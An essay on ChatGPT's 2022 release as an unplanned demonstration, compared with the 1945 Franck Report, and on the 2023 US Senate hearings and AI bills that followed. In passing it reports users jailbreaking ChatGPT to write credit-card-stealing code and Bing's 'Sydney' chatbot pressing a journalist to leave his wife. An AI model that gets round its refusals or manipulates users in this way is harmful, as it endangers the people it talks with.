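# ChatGPT's release as an unplanned demonstration, and its effect on AI policy in 2023

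## What the Franck Report asked of a demonstration

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, and people could use it for free on a web page. During 2023, committees of the US Congress held hearings on artificial intelligence (AI), President Joe Biden signed an executive order on it, the British government hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, and the European Union settled the main terms of its AI Act. The EU had been working on that law since 2021, so the order of the dates alone does not show what ChatGPT caused.

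*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed that the United States demonstrate the atomic bomb in an uninhabited place, before the world's representatives, in the hope of an agreement to control it. ChatGPT's launch also gave officials and the public a direct look at a new technology before they decided how to govern it, though nobody arranged the launch for that purpose and it destroyed nothing.

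A demonstration here means an event that shows people what a technology can do before they decide how to govern it. The Franck Report of 1945 proposed staging one to influence policy, whereas an unplanned demonstration influences policy without anyone having arranged it for that purpose.

Comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb are common and easy to overdo. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, published in the same month as ChatGPT's release, advises readers to treat the bomb's history as another traveller's account of a nearby country, not as a map. He notes that AI is not itself a weapon, and that companies may take the place of competing national programmes. The comparison is also useful where it fails, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues about nuclear policies that would not work for AI. The 1945 proposal is worth describing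 in detail mainly because Franck and his colleagues spelled out what they thought a demonstration needed in order to work.

### Who wrote it, and for whom

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago was part of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, and worked on producing the material for the bomb's core. In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee, a temporary advisory body on atomic policy (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Interim Committee*, 2014). On 1 June it concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton reported this conclusion to the Chicago staff, whose work had slowed while Los Alamos raced to finish the weapon, and a group of them formed a committee to study the question of the bomb's use.

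James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the committee. The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had helped alert President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb. After Germany's defeat, he worried that the bomb would be used on Japan. Rabinowitch drafted the text and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb on Japan.

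Franck and his colleagues finished the report on 11 June 1945 and meant it for Stimson and the Interim Committee. Franck took it to Washington the next day. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Stimson falsely told Franck that the Secretary was out of town, so he left the report with an assistant, and Stimson may never have seen it. Manhattan Project officials disliked the report enough to ink over some of its sentences, even in the original.

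### Why the manner of the first showing mattered

The Franck Report began by ruling out the ways in which the United States might stay safe alone. Secrecy would fail because the basic physics was common knowledge and Russian scientists could retrace the American steps within a few years. Buying up the world's uranium would also fail, since a country as large as the Soviet Union probably had some of its own. A bigger stockpile would not help much either. An enemy afraid of being outnumbered might be more tempted to strike first, and the committee thought it would be easy to pick a hundred blocks of five square miles in the United States whose simultaneous destruction would stagger the country.

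The Franck Report saw two remaining protections. One was to scatter America's industry and the population of its large cities across the continent, which the report admitted would radically change the country's social and economic structure. The other was an international agreement against a nuclear arms race. The report was fairly hopeful about this because every government, including Moscow, had reason to dread nuclear war. The obstacle was a lack of trust rather than of desire for an agreement.

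The Franck Report based its proposal on the view that trust was scarce, and that the way the world first learned of the bomb could increase or reduce it. The report argued that a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly dropped it on a city would find it very hard to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. It suggested instead a demonstration before representatives of all the United Nations, then the name of the wartime alliance, "on the desert or a barren island".

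### What the showing needed in order to work

The authors never list their conditions, but the argument needs five, and it weakens if any one of them fails.

The demonstration had to harm nobody. It was meant partly to show the audience that the United States had held back, and the committee drafted a line saying so: "You see what weapon we had but did not use." The condition applied only to this first demonstration. The Franck Report allowed that the United States might afterwards use the bomb on Japan if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

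The Franck Report called for a demonstration before the governments whose agreement its plan required. These were mainly the Soviet Union, the other allies and the neutral countries, rather than Japan, because they could either build their own bombs or help set up a system of control.

The demonstration had to make the danger itself visible. A delegate watching the explosion from a safe distance would have needed little explanation, and no physics, to grasp what the bomb would do to a city. The Franck Report described its signatories as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware, and the demonstration was meant to make that danger known in a morning.

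This is hard to reconcile with the wish to harm nobody, as critics noticed at the time. In a cover note to the paper, Compton objected that if the United States did not use the bomb in the war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one. Ord records a similar thought from the physicist Edward Teller, who suggested in early July that using the bomb in combat might help people see how bad the weapons were. Most of the atomic scientists feared the opposite, that use would set a precedent for more use. Ord supposes that both effects are real and says it is unclear which is stronger. I doubt one case can settle that, but any demonstration faces the same difficulty, because making it safer leaves more for its audience to imagine.

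The demonstration must include an offer by the weapon's owner to give it up. Without that offer, showing foreign delegates a new bomb is a threat. The two surviving wordings differ on the terms of the offer. In the original, the United States declares itself ready to renounce the bomb's use and to join other nations in supervising it. In a later published text, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), it would renounce the bomb's use only if other nations did the same and agreed to efficient control. Both versions assume an owner able to make the offer, and in 1945 the only owner was a government.

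The Franck Report called for an agreement between governments immediately after the demonstration. The committee did not think goodwill would be enough, so it outlined two schemes that governments might sign. They could ration uranium ore, so that no country received enough for large-scale separation of the explosive isotope, or they could allow unlimited production and keep exact records of every pound mined. Both schemes needed inspectors because, the report argued, no state could stake its existence on other nations' signatures. The committee called these preliminary suggestions for statesmen and lawyers to work out, but they would at least have given the observers in the desert something to discuss.

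### The flying start, and the case for waiting

The Franck Report called for a quick agreement because a demonstration would show every government both that the bomb was dangerous and that it could be built. Until then, other countries could only guess that it would work. If no agreement came immediately after the first demonstration, the report warned, the result would be "a flying start of an unlimited armaments race". Elsewhere it said the race would begin no later than the morning after. It estimated that other countries would then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level if American work continued at full pace.

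The advice therefore depends on how likely international control seems. If agreement seems likely, the United States should demonstrate the bomb early. If it seems unlikely, the United States should not use the bomb early on Japan and, in the committee's view, perhaps should not demonstrate it early either. The first stage of production had taken roughly three years, and the committee expected a second stage, which would turn more abundant materials into explosive, to yield a really substantial stockpile in five or six years. If a race was coming anyway, the United States should delay its start at least until it had that stockpile.

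The Franck Report acknowledged that waiting had drawbacks. Without a demonstration, the public might not pay for further work, and enough information might leak to start other countries racing while American work stalled. Once other countries confirmed the secrecy, it could also create the distrust the plan was meant to avoid. The report left the choice to the country's highest political leaders.

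Officials turned the idea down within days. On 16 June, the Interim Committee's panel of scientists replied that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*). Franck's group had set a different test. Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, finds that neither the committee nor its panel seriously considered the proposals for international control.

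ChatGPT's launch seems to fit these conditions poorly. It destroyed nothing, but its audience was whoever opened the web page, which included officials only by chance. Those people saw a program write fluent text and had to infer any larger danger. OpenAI was putting a product into use, which is nearly the opposite of offering to renounce it, and no international agreement immediately followed. The Franck Report's warning about a race applies more easily than its hope of a treaty, because competitors learn of a public success as quickly as regulators do.

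### Focusing events and policy windows

The 1945 argument is about how a demonstration should affect governments, and political scientists have since studied how sudden events actually affect them. The two terms they use most come from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that draws public and official attention to an issue. A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that action becomes possible. Suppose parents have asked for years for a traffic light outside a school, and the town engineer already has a costed plan. A car injures a child at the crossing, the local paper reports it, and the council, which faces an election in the spring, approves the money within a month. The accident is the focusing event, and the window is the weeks in which the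 council was willing to fund the light. Without a ready plan, attention might have moved on before anyone drew one up.

Whether ChatGPT's launch counts as a focusing event depends on the definition. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses the stricter one that its co-author Thomas Birkland gave in 1997: the event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals possible future harm to a definable place or community, and policy makers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland had earthquakes and oil spills in mind. ChatGPT's launch was sudden, and policy makers and the public learned of it together, but it meets the harm condition only through the future harm people thought it revealed.

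Kingdon's own definition was looser, covering powerful symbols and a policy maker's personal experience as well as disasters. A senator trying ChatGPT fits the category of personal experience fairly well. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a conference paper marked as work in progress, proposed dropping symbols and personal experience because neither happens at a definite time and place.

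Most scholars of the launch itself have gone ahead without settling this question. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) treats the launch as a focusing event, though one that sped up the concentration of power in large technology companies. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) also treats it as a focusing event, and calls it "carefully staged". That phrase refers to publicity for a product, with free access and coordinated announcements, rather than to staging for governments. It is compatible with "unplanned" because a company can plan a launch closely without planning how legislators will respond.

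### Four questions for the events of 2023

Asking four questions about each government hearing, order, summit and law on AI in the year after ChatGPT's release makes it harder to carelessly credit ChatGPT with all of them.

1. What was already under way before the launch? Birkland argues that focusing events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill led to the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, for instance, by ending a long legislative deadlock.
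2. Do the documents, or the people involved, cite ChatGPT? This would be a change from earlier habits: *Looking through a policy window*, an analysis of 63 strategic AI documents from the US federal government between 2016 and 2020, found minimal attention to focusing events. A citation is still weak evidence alone, because large events turn into symbols that people on every side use for ends they already had. An official's account of what changed her mind is worth more than a line in a preamble. Silence proves little, since she may have used the chatbot and not mentioned it.
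3. What changed, and when? Attention is easier to shift than law. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings regularly fill the agenda and seldom produce legislation. Timing matters because windows close. Birkland has looked for an event's effects in the two years after it, which for ChatGPT means up to the end of November 2024, though he allows that some effects take much longer.
4. What of it is still in force? New legislation after an event does not show that anyone learned from it, and some of it only sends more money to existing programmes. Franck's committee would have asked something stricter, whether any inspector has the power to check.

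## The launch of ChatGPT and why it surprised its makers

OpenAI built ChatGPT to improve its language models, and nearly dropped it. The company began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. By 2022 it also had a profit-making arm with money from Microsoft, and it let software developers build on GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. GPT-3 was powerful, but users struggled to make it do exactly what they wanted. One team thought a chatbot would help, because conversation would give the model constant feedback on how well it was doing. The team began building one in early 2022, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023).

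### Shelved, then released

The first testers liked the chatbot less than OpenAI had hoped. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kahn that people were unsure what they were supposed to talk to it about. OpenAI switched to building expert chatbots for particular professions, but then found it lacked the right data to train them. *Forbes* reported that chief executive Sam Altman and his colleagues shelved the general chatbot in the autumn (quoted in Willison, 2025). They revived it in November, after the specialised versions had failed to catch on inside the company. Brockman described the release as close to a last desperate attempt and admitted he had not known whether it would work.

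John Schulman, a co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, remembered a more positive response from testers, telling Heaven (2023) in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that they had liked it. Both accounts may be right, since people can enjoy a program without knowing what to use it for.

OpenAI was also thinking about its rivals. *Forbes* linked the change of plan partly to the excitement around tools like Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, Altman wrote that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. The email became public in 2026 through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and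 Willison reproduces part of it. It concerns a different product, so it cannot by itself explain ChatGPT's launch, but it shows how Altman thought about releases two months earlier. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, but told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence.

By then OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, which it expected to attract attention. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that OpenAI planned to spend six months making GPT-4 safer and better at following users' intentions. Giving researchers access to ChatGPT was one way to gather feedback for that work. Techyes (2024) describes staff arguing over whether to wait for the stronger model, or to narrow the chatbot to a tool for meetings, writing or coding. Schulman argued for keeping it broad. The team saw chatbots as a neglected field with no successful precedent, and Meta had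 withdrawn Galactica, a chatbot that generated false research, about a week before the launch. Murati recalled worrying that week that ChatGPT was not good enough.

### A "low-key research preview"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November with a blog post and a Twitter thread in which Altman called it an early demo and "very much a research release". Inside the company, people called it a "low-key research preview", a phrase employees later printed on laptop stickers. *The Atlantic* reported, in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduces, that many staff who were not directly involved did not realise the launch had happened, including some in safety roles. Some who did know bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and Brockman announced a million users within five days.

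*The Atlantic* drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, as Tech Policy Press notes, though the story of the bets came from only one. Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board at the time, later gave an account that fits the employees' version, saying the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. She made the remark in an interview while explaining why the board had dismissed Altman in 2023, so she had reason to stress what he kept from her (Fortune, 2024).

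The people who built ChatGPT compared it with their own earlier models and saw little change. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the team, told Heaven that they had not wanted to oversell it as a fundamental advance. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that staff worked on the models so much that they forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders. She said the team also did not see ChatGPT as a completely new risk, since GPT-3.5, the family of models beneath it, was already in use. Altman told an audience in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the hype. Jan Leike, who led the team working to make AI do what its users want, said about three months after the launch that OpenAI still did not understand what was driving the response.

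### How many people used it

The figure of one million users in five days comes from OpenAI. The more famous figure, 100 million monthly users by January 2023, is an outside estimate from a research note by analysts at the bank UBS. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023), a Reuters article from early February, reported the estimate. The analysts used data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. Their note put the average at about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double the December level.

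*ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives the UBS note's monthly figure as 123 million people, whom it calls "active users" in one place and "unique visitors" in another. The note also reported 116% growth in a month, which implies about 57 million visitors in December.

The number of visitors to a website is not an exact count of the people using a chatbot. Someone with a phone and a laptop may be counted twice, and people who found the service overloaded may be counted too. Carr mentions such overload notices in *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, written for Similarweb, and the firm states in its disclaimer that its numbers include estimates and extrapolations. The claim of a record is weaker still, because the figures for TikTok and Instagram came from another firm, Sensor Tower.

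These qualifications soon disappeared. In February 2023, MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* still attributed the figure to "some estimates". By the first anniversary, Capital Brief's *From accident to US$86 billion startup* stated as fact that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months. The exact number hardly matters for ChatGPT's effect on policy. Even if the true figure was half the estimate, tens of millions of people had opened the page within two months, and any curious legislator or aide could have done the same.

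### Whether OpenAI staged it

Rauchfleisch and colleagues call the launch "carefully staged" and treat it as a media event in the sense of the communication scholars Daniel Dayan and Elihu Katz, a high-visibility occasion designed to focus public attention and give people a shared experience. They base this on the free access and the publicity, interpreted using a theory of such events, and not on any insider's account of how OpenAI planned the launch.

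The insiders' accounts make it hard to believe that OpenAI planned the launch as a spectacle. A company doing so would normally tell its staff and board and prepare for heavy demand. Heaven describes a launch with "zero fanfare". The main incentive for users was a feedback contest with a prize of up to $500 in credits for OpenAI's services. People at OpenAI told most of these stories later, when a humble beginning made the company's success look better, but the blog post and Altman's thread from launch day are just as modest.

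Rauchfleisch and colleagues have better support for their claim that OpenAI meant the launch to show people something. Altman later wrote on his blog that a demo "would show people something important about the future" and help OpenAI improve its models. He seems to have held this view more strongly than his colleagues. According to Fast Company Middle East, he told Bloomberg that the rest of the company had asked why he was making them launch it. In *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI*, an article from *The Atlantic* reproduced on Magzter, he argues that the public could not have prepared for the shock if OpenAI had worked in private for five more years. The same article, in a passage quoted by The Servitor, calls ChatGPT "a way of serving notice".

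Altman gave these more ambitious reasons after the launch had succeeded, although he did use the word "demo" on the day. The reasons support the view that he wanted to show the public what was coming. No account describes anyone at OpenAI arranging the launch to influence legislators, so its effect on policy was still unplanned, even if Altman intended more than his staff did.

### What was new about ChatGPT

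Most of the technology behind ChatGPT was already available. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 since 2020 and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, since January 2022. Developers reached these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another and get text back. OpenAI had not pitched any of them to the general public. Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT, and Schulman said that scores on standard tests of ability barely differed between the models.

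One change was the chat window, which was free to anyone who signed up. A person could type an ordinary sentence, read the reply and ask for something different. Before that, people without technical skills would have had little reason to seek out the models. OpenAI had noticed that developers enjoyed talking with a model in the "playground", a feature for trying out the API, and this gave Altman the idea for the demo.

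The other change was more training on human feedback, a method OpenAI had already used for InstructGPT and now applied to conversation. OpenAI (2022) described the process in its launch post. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. The trainers then ranked several of the model's replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot over several rounds to produce replies that the reward model scored highly.

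This made the answers more useful and also shaped their style. ChatGPT was wordy because the trainers preferred longer answers that looked thorough. They also liked answers that identified the model as a program. According to Leike, nobody had explicitly written in the stock phrase about being a language model trained by OpenAI, and it emerged because the raters ranked it highly.

The launch was therefore a little like an experiment. The underlying ability had hardly changed, so if an official ignored language models in early 2022 and took them seriously by the following January, the cause was probably easier access and a friendlier program. It was far from a controlled experiment, though, because by January newspapers and colleagues were also talking about ChatGPT. Murati made the same comparison from OpenAI's side. She said the technology behind the API and the chatbot was fundamentally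 the same, but the public's reaction was totally different.

### What a new user saw in December 2022

New users signed up for a free account and could type whatever they liked. In the first 24 hours, Kahn reports, a software executive used ChatGPT to debug his code, a food blogger got a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, and a Stanford dermatologist asked it medical questions. Many students used it for homework. ChatGPT answered in about a second, could not cite its sources, and had almost no information about events after 2021.

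One of the samples in OpenAI's launch post shows why ChatGPT impressed people. The user asks about the time Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT accepts the mistake and replies that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT points out that Columbus died in 1506, then plays along and imagines what might surprise him.

Another sample, about computer code, contains a confident error. The user pastes in part of a program that is losing its error messages. The code uses a channel, which carries values from one part of a program to another, and its second instruction closes that channel when the function finishes. ChatGPT sensibly asks for more context. When the user suggests that something is wrong with the channel, it replies that the channel "is never closed" and supplies a line to close it.

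The user's code already closed the channel. With the extra line, the program would try to close it twice, which causes a crash in Go, the language of the sample. The line also misspells the channel's name, so the program would not run as written. ChatGPT surrounds the advice with remarks about needing more information, but it states the false claim about the code flatly. Someone who knew no Go would probably have taken the answer for patient expert help.

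OpenAI warned in the same post that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect or nonsensical answers, and explained why this was hard to fix. The ranking stage had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. Training it to imitate sample answers could also mislead it, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, but the samples reflected what the trainers knew. If a trainer writes a date from memory, a model that never learned that date may learn to make one up.

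ChatGPT was also sensitive to wording. It might reply that it did not know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight rephrasing. Two officials who typed almost the same question could therefore form opposite impressions of it.

### The launch against the conditions of 1945

The launch meets some of the five conditions in the Franck Report's argument much better than others.

ChatGPT did some harm. It invented facts, and at the start of February 2023 Hu reported worries about cheating and misinformation. Users got past its refusals with workarounds known as jailbreaks, and got it to write code for stealing credit card numbers. In March, a software bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations.

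The most notorious episode involved Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which used a newer OpenAI model. In February, the Bing chatbot called itself Sydney, told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife. *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (Yao, 2023) reports that Brockman described such incidents as the pain of learning. These problems were real, but much smaller than what the Franck Report was trying to prevent.

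Franck's committee wanted its demonstration to be seen by the governments whose agreement it needed. ChatGPT reached a far larger audience that nobody had chosen, and the first people to comment on it were not typical. Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries. People whose jobs require programming or mathematics tended to join the discussion earlier and to be more positive, while people who mainly write for a living joined later and were more sceptical. The discussion grew more critical mainly because new sceptics arrived, as the early enthusiasts mostly kept their views. An official who followed Twitter in December 2022 would have seen a more positive reaction than one who looked in February.

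ChatGPT showed people its abilities much more clearly than the harm it might do them. Its most common fault, making things up, made it look unreliable rather than dangerous. Altman said in January 2023 that the worst outcome of AI was "lights-out for all of us", but nobody could see that risk in a chat window. People had to take his word for it or imagine a much stronger system. The Bing conversation came closer to showing the danger, because the chatbot behaved in a way its makers had not intended, but it startled only one journalist.

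Franck's delegates would have watched a single explosion, but ChatGPT's users had the advantage of testing it as often as they liked, with their own questions. Altman thought this would calm people down. He said a first demo looks incredible, but the weaknesses show after a hundred tries.

Franck's committee had wanted the United States to be able to tell the world that it had the bomb and had not used it. OpenAI made no such offer of restraint when it launched ChatGPT. The launch post presents the release as the latest step in "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, learns from how people use it, and then releases a stronger one. OpenAI did have a stronger unreleased model, GPT-4, and was spending months on its safety, but the launch post doesn't mention it, and the company intended to release it later. By early February OpenAI was selling a $20 monthly subscription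 to ChatGPT.

In its launch post, OpenAI asked users for feedback and proposed nothing to governments. Companies responded first. Google reportedly declared an internal "code red", and Kahn describes venture capital firms scrambling for shares in OpenAI while Microsoft invested as much as $10 billion more. Altman had hoped in October that releasing a model would make it harder for new competitors to raise money. But Teo reports in *ChatGPT just turned one* that, a year after the launch, investment in AI start-ups had held up while other start-ups were getting less, and Google, Meta and Amazon had all released competing products.

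## Hearings and bills in the US Congress

A few members of Congress reacted to ChatGPT almost as quickly as investors, who had responded within weeks. On 23 January 2023 the *New York Times* published an opinion piece in which Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, urged Congress to regulate AI. A summary posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2023) quotes him as both "enthralled by AI" and "freaked out" by it. Lieu wrote that he was one of only three members with a degree in computer science. The dangers he named included self-driving vehicles and facial recognition, which people had argued about for years before ChatGPT's launch.

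Three days later he introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written. His prompt, reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the chatbot that it was Congressman Lieu and asked for a resolution supporting a focus on AI in Congress. ChatGPT replied with four clauses about AI's benefits and Congress's responsibilities, followed by a declaration that the House supported the focus. A resolution of this kind records an opinion and does not make law. The law firm Akin Gump's *Introduction of First-Ever AI-Generated Federal Legislation* (2023) lists it as H. Res. 66 and as the first AI-focused measure of the new Congress. The text mentions no chatbot or other particular system, and its points could have been made before ChatGPT's release.

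The same week, Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, used ChatGPT to write a speech for the House floor, according to Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023). The speech was about a joint American and Israeli AI research centre, which bills in the previous Congress had proposed. Auchincloss and Lieu were already interested in AI policy, and using ChatGPT helped them get reporters' attention.

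### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The best-known hearing of the year took place before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) is a rush transcript published the same day. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened with a recording of what sounded like his own voice, warning about technology that outpaces regulation. He then said that voice-cloning software had produced the audio from his floor speeches, and that ChatGPT had written the words when he asked it how he would open the hearing.

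This was a small, staged demonstration that combined two different technologies. Blumenthal said he kept thinking that the program might have written an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender or of Vladimir Putin's leadership. Like ChatGPT's first users, his listeners still had to imagine the harm, but he described it for them. The demonstration evidently worked well enough for him to remind people of it when he opened the next hearing (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*).

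Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. He also said they could not have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". The public attention was new, but Congress had held hearings on AI before. On 30 November 2016, six years to the day before ChatGPT's launch, Greg Brockman of OpenAI testified at a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", held by a Senate subcommittee under Ted Cruz.

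Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, reminded viewers that AI was not new and that their phones already used it to suggest replies and correct spelling. He said the new tools felt "very tangible" because of their interface and what they produced. OpenAI's staff similarly thought that easier access mattered more than any leap in ability.

Several senators had tried the tools themselves or had their staff do it:

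- Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked ChatGPT whether Congress should regulate AI and found the answer balanced. She had also asked for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks, and used the result to press OpenAI on paying musicians.
- Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and her staff asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in a Lutheran church. It sent voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street.
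- Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said her staff had used an AI tool to write a speech in her style about the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. She thought it was really good.

These remarks show what the senators noticed when they or their staff used the tools, but not that using them changed anyone's mind. Each senator found a vivid example of a concern related to her job. Blackburn represents Nashville's songwriters, and Klobuchar chaired the committee that handles election law and had already introduced a bill on AI in political advertising.

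### What Altman asked for

Three witnesses testified: Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each of them for two or three specific reforms.

Altman said he would create a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke licences. He would also have the government set safety standards, meaning specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Finally, he proposed that independent experts audit whether models met the standards.

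Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the law should draw the line. Altman replied that the easiest way would be a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which legal duties apply. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which is harder to write. Pressed for examples, he suggested models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted to exempt start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects from the strictest rules.

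When Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast, Altman replied that he was proposing licences for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do at the time. His proposal would therefore not have applied to ChatGPT, which had prompted the hearing.

Marcus supported an agency and went further by calling for a safety review before any wide release, like the one for new medicines. He argued that somebody should check a product before a hundred million people use it. He also wanted the agency to monitor systems after release and have the power to recall them. Montgomery disagreed with both men. IBM favoured rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk to people was greatest, and she thought existing agencies could enforce them. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican who wanted an agency modelled on nuclear licensing, found her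 answer hard to believe.

Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. OpenAI's request for regulation was closer to the offer in the Franck Report than anything in ChatGPT's launch post, because the maker of the technology was inviting government control. But OpenAI was not offering to give anything up, and a licensing system can protect the companies that already have licences. Altman's October 2022 email about holding back competitors is a reason to be cautious about his enthusiasm for regulation, while his wish to exempt small developers is a reason to trust it more.

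In May 2023, Altman also gave the senators his usual argument that releasing systems early gives people time to adjust, and this time he included them among those people.

### The lesson of social media

The senators talked about social media almost as much as about AI. Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and that children had suffered as a result. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said Congress must not be as late again. Much of the argument concerned Section 230, a 1996 provision that largely shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Graham described a mother who complained three times to a company about an app that bullies were using against her child, got no response, and could not sue after the child's suicide. Altman agreed that Section 230 was the wrong framework for AI.

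But he objected to the comparison. He said that ChatGPT writes text for one person and the text then spreads through social media or in other ways, so the remedy has to be different. Marcus made the related legal point that generating content is different from reproducing it.

This regret was older than ChatGPT. Durbin told the hearing that the week before, his committee had unanimously approved four bills against the abuse of children online, after almost two decades of waiting. Senators in both parties were already prepared to regulate a technology company when ChatGPT arrived, and its release drew their attention to OpenAI.

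Congress also had a poor record of turning its readiness to act into law. Lenhart (2024), in *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress*, recalls starting 2023 as a congressional technology staffer and reflecting on how much advocacy had gone into attempts to pass data protection and competition reforms. On the day of the hearing, PBS's *Watch live* reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules.

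### Schumer's framework and the closed forums

On 21 June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, presented his SAFE Innovation Framework, a set of aims for future legislation. The aims were security, accountability, democratic foundations, the ability to explain what AI systems do, and continued innovation. Schumer argued that ordinary committee hearings would take too long, and announced a series of "Insight Forums" where experts would brief senators together.

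Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine AI Insight Forums behind closed doors from 13 September to 6 December 2023. The first brought Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates together with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer said afterwards that everyone raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. Some senators, including Elizabeth Warren, objected to letting technology billionaires brief the Senate in private. Schumer's group chose the speakers, so the evidence was curated, but the forums addressed what the law should contain, which senators could not learn by trying a chatbot.

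Schumer and three colleagues, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, published the resulting roadmap on 15 May 2024, a day short of a year after Altman's testimony. It left most of the drafting to the Senate's committees and did not propose a licensing agency. Its most definite recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-military AI to at least $32 billion a year, a figure from a national security commission's 2021 report. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, since the figure predated ChatGPT.

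### Had the rise already begun?

The usual evidence that ChatGPT changed Congress is the number of AI-related bills. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 88 in 2022 and 181 in 2023. It says the increase "likely reflects" growing awareness of technologies such as ChatGPT, but this is an untested interpretation. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* lowered the 2023 figure to 171 and counted 221 bills in 2024.

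Part of the jump from 2022 to 2023 comes from the two-year cycle of Congress. Members usually file more bills in the first year, because a bill introduced then stays alive in the second. Since 2023 was a first year and 2022 a second, it is fairer to compare 2023 with 2021, for which an earlier edition of the index counted about 130 bills. On that basis the number rose by between 30 and 40 per cent, rather than doubling. The 2024 figure is more impressive, because 2024 was also a second year and its figure was two and a half times that of 2022.

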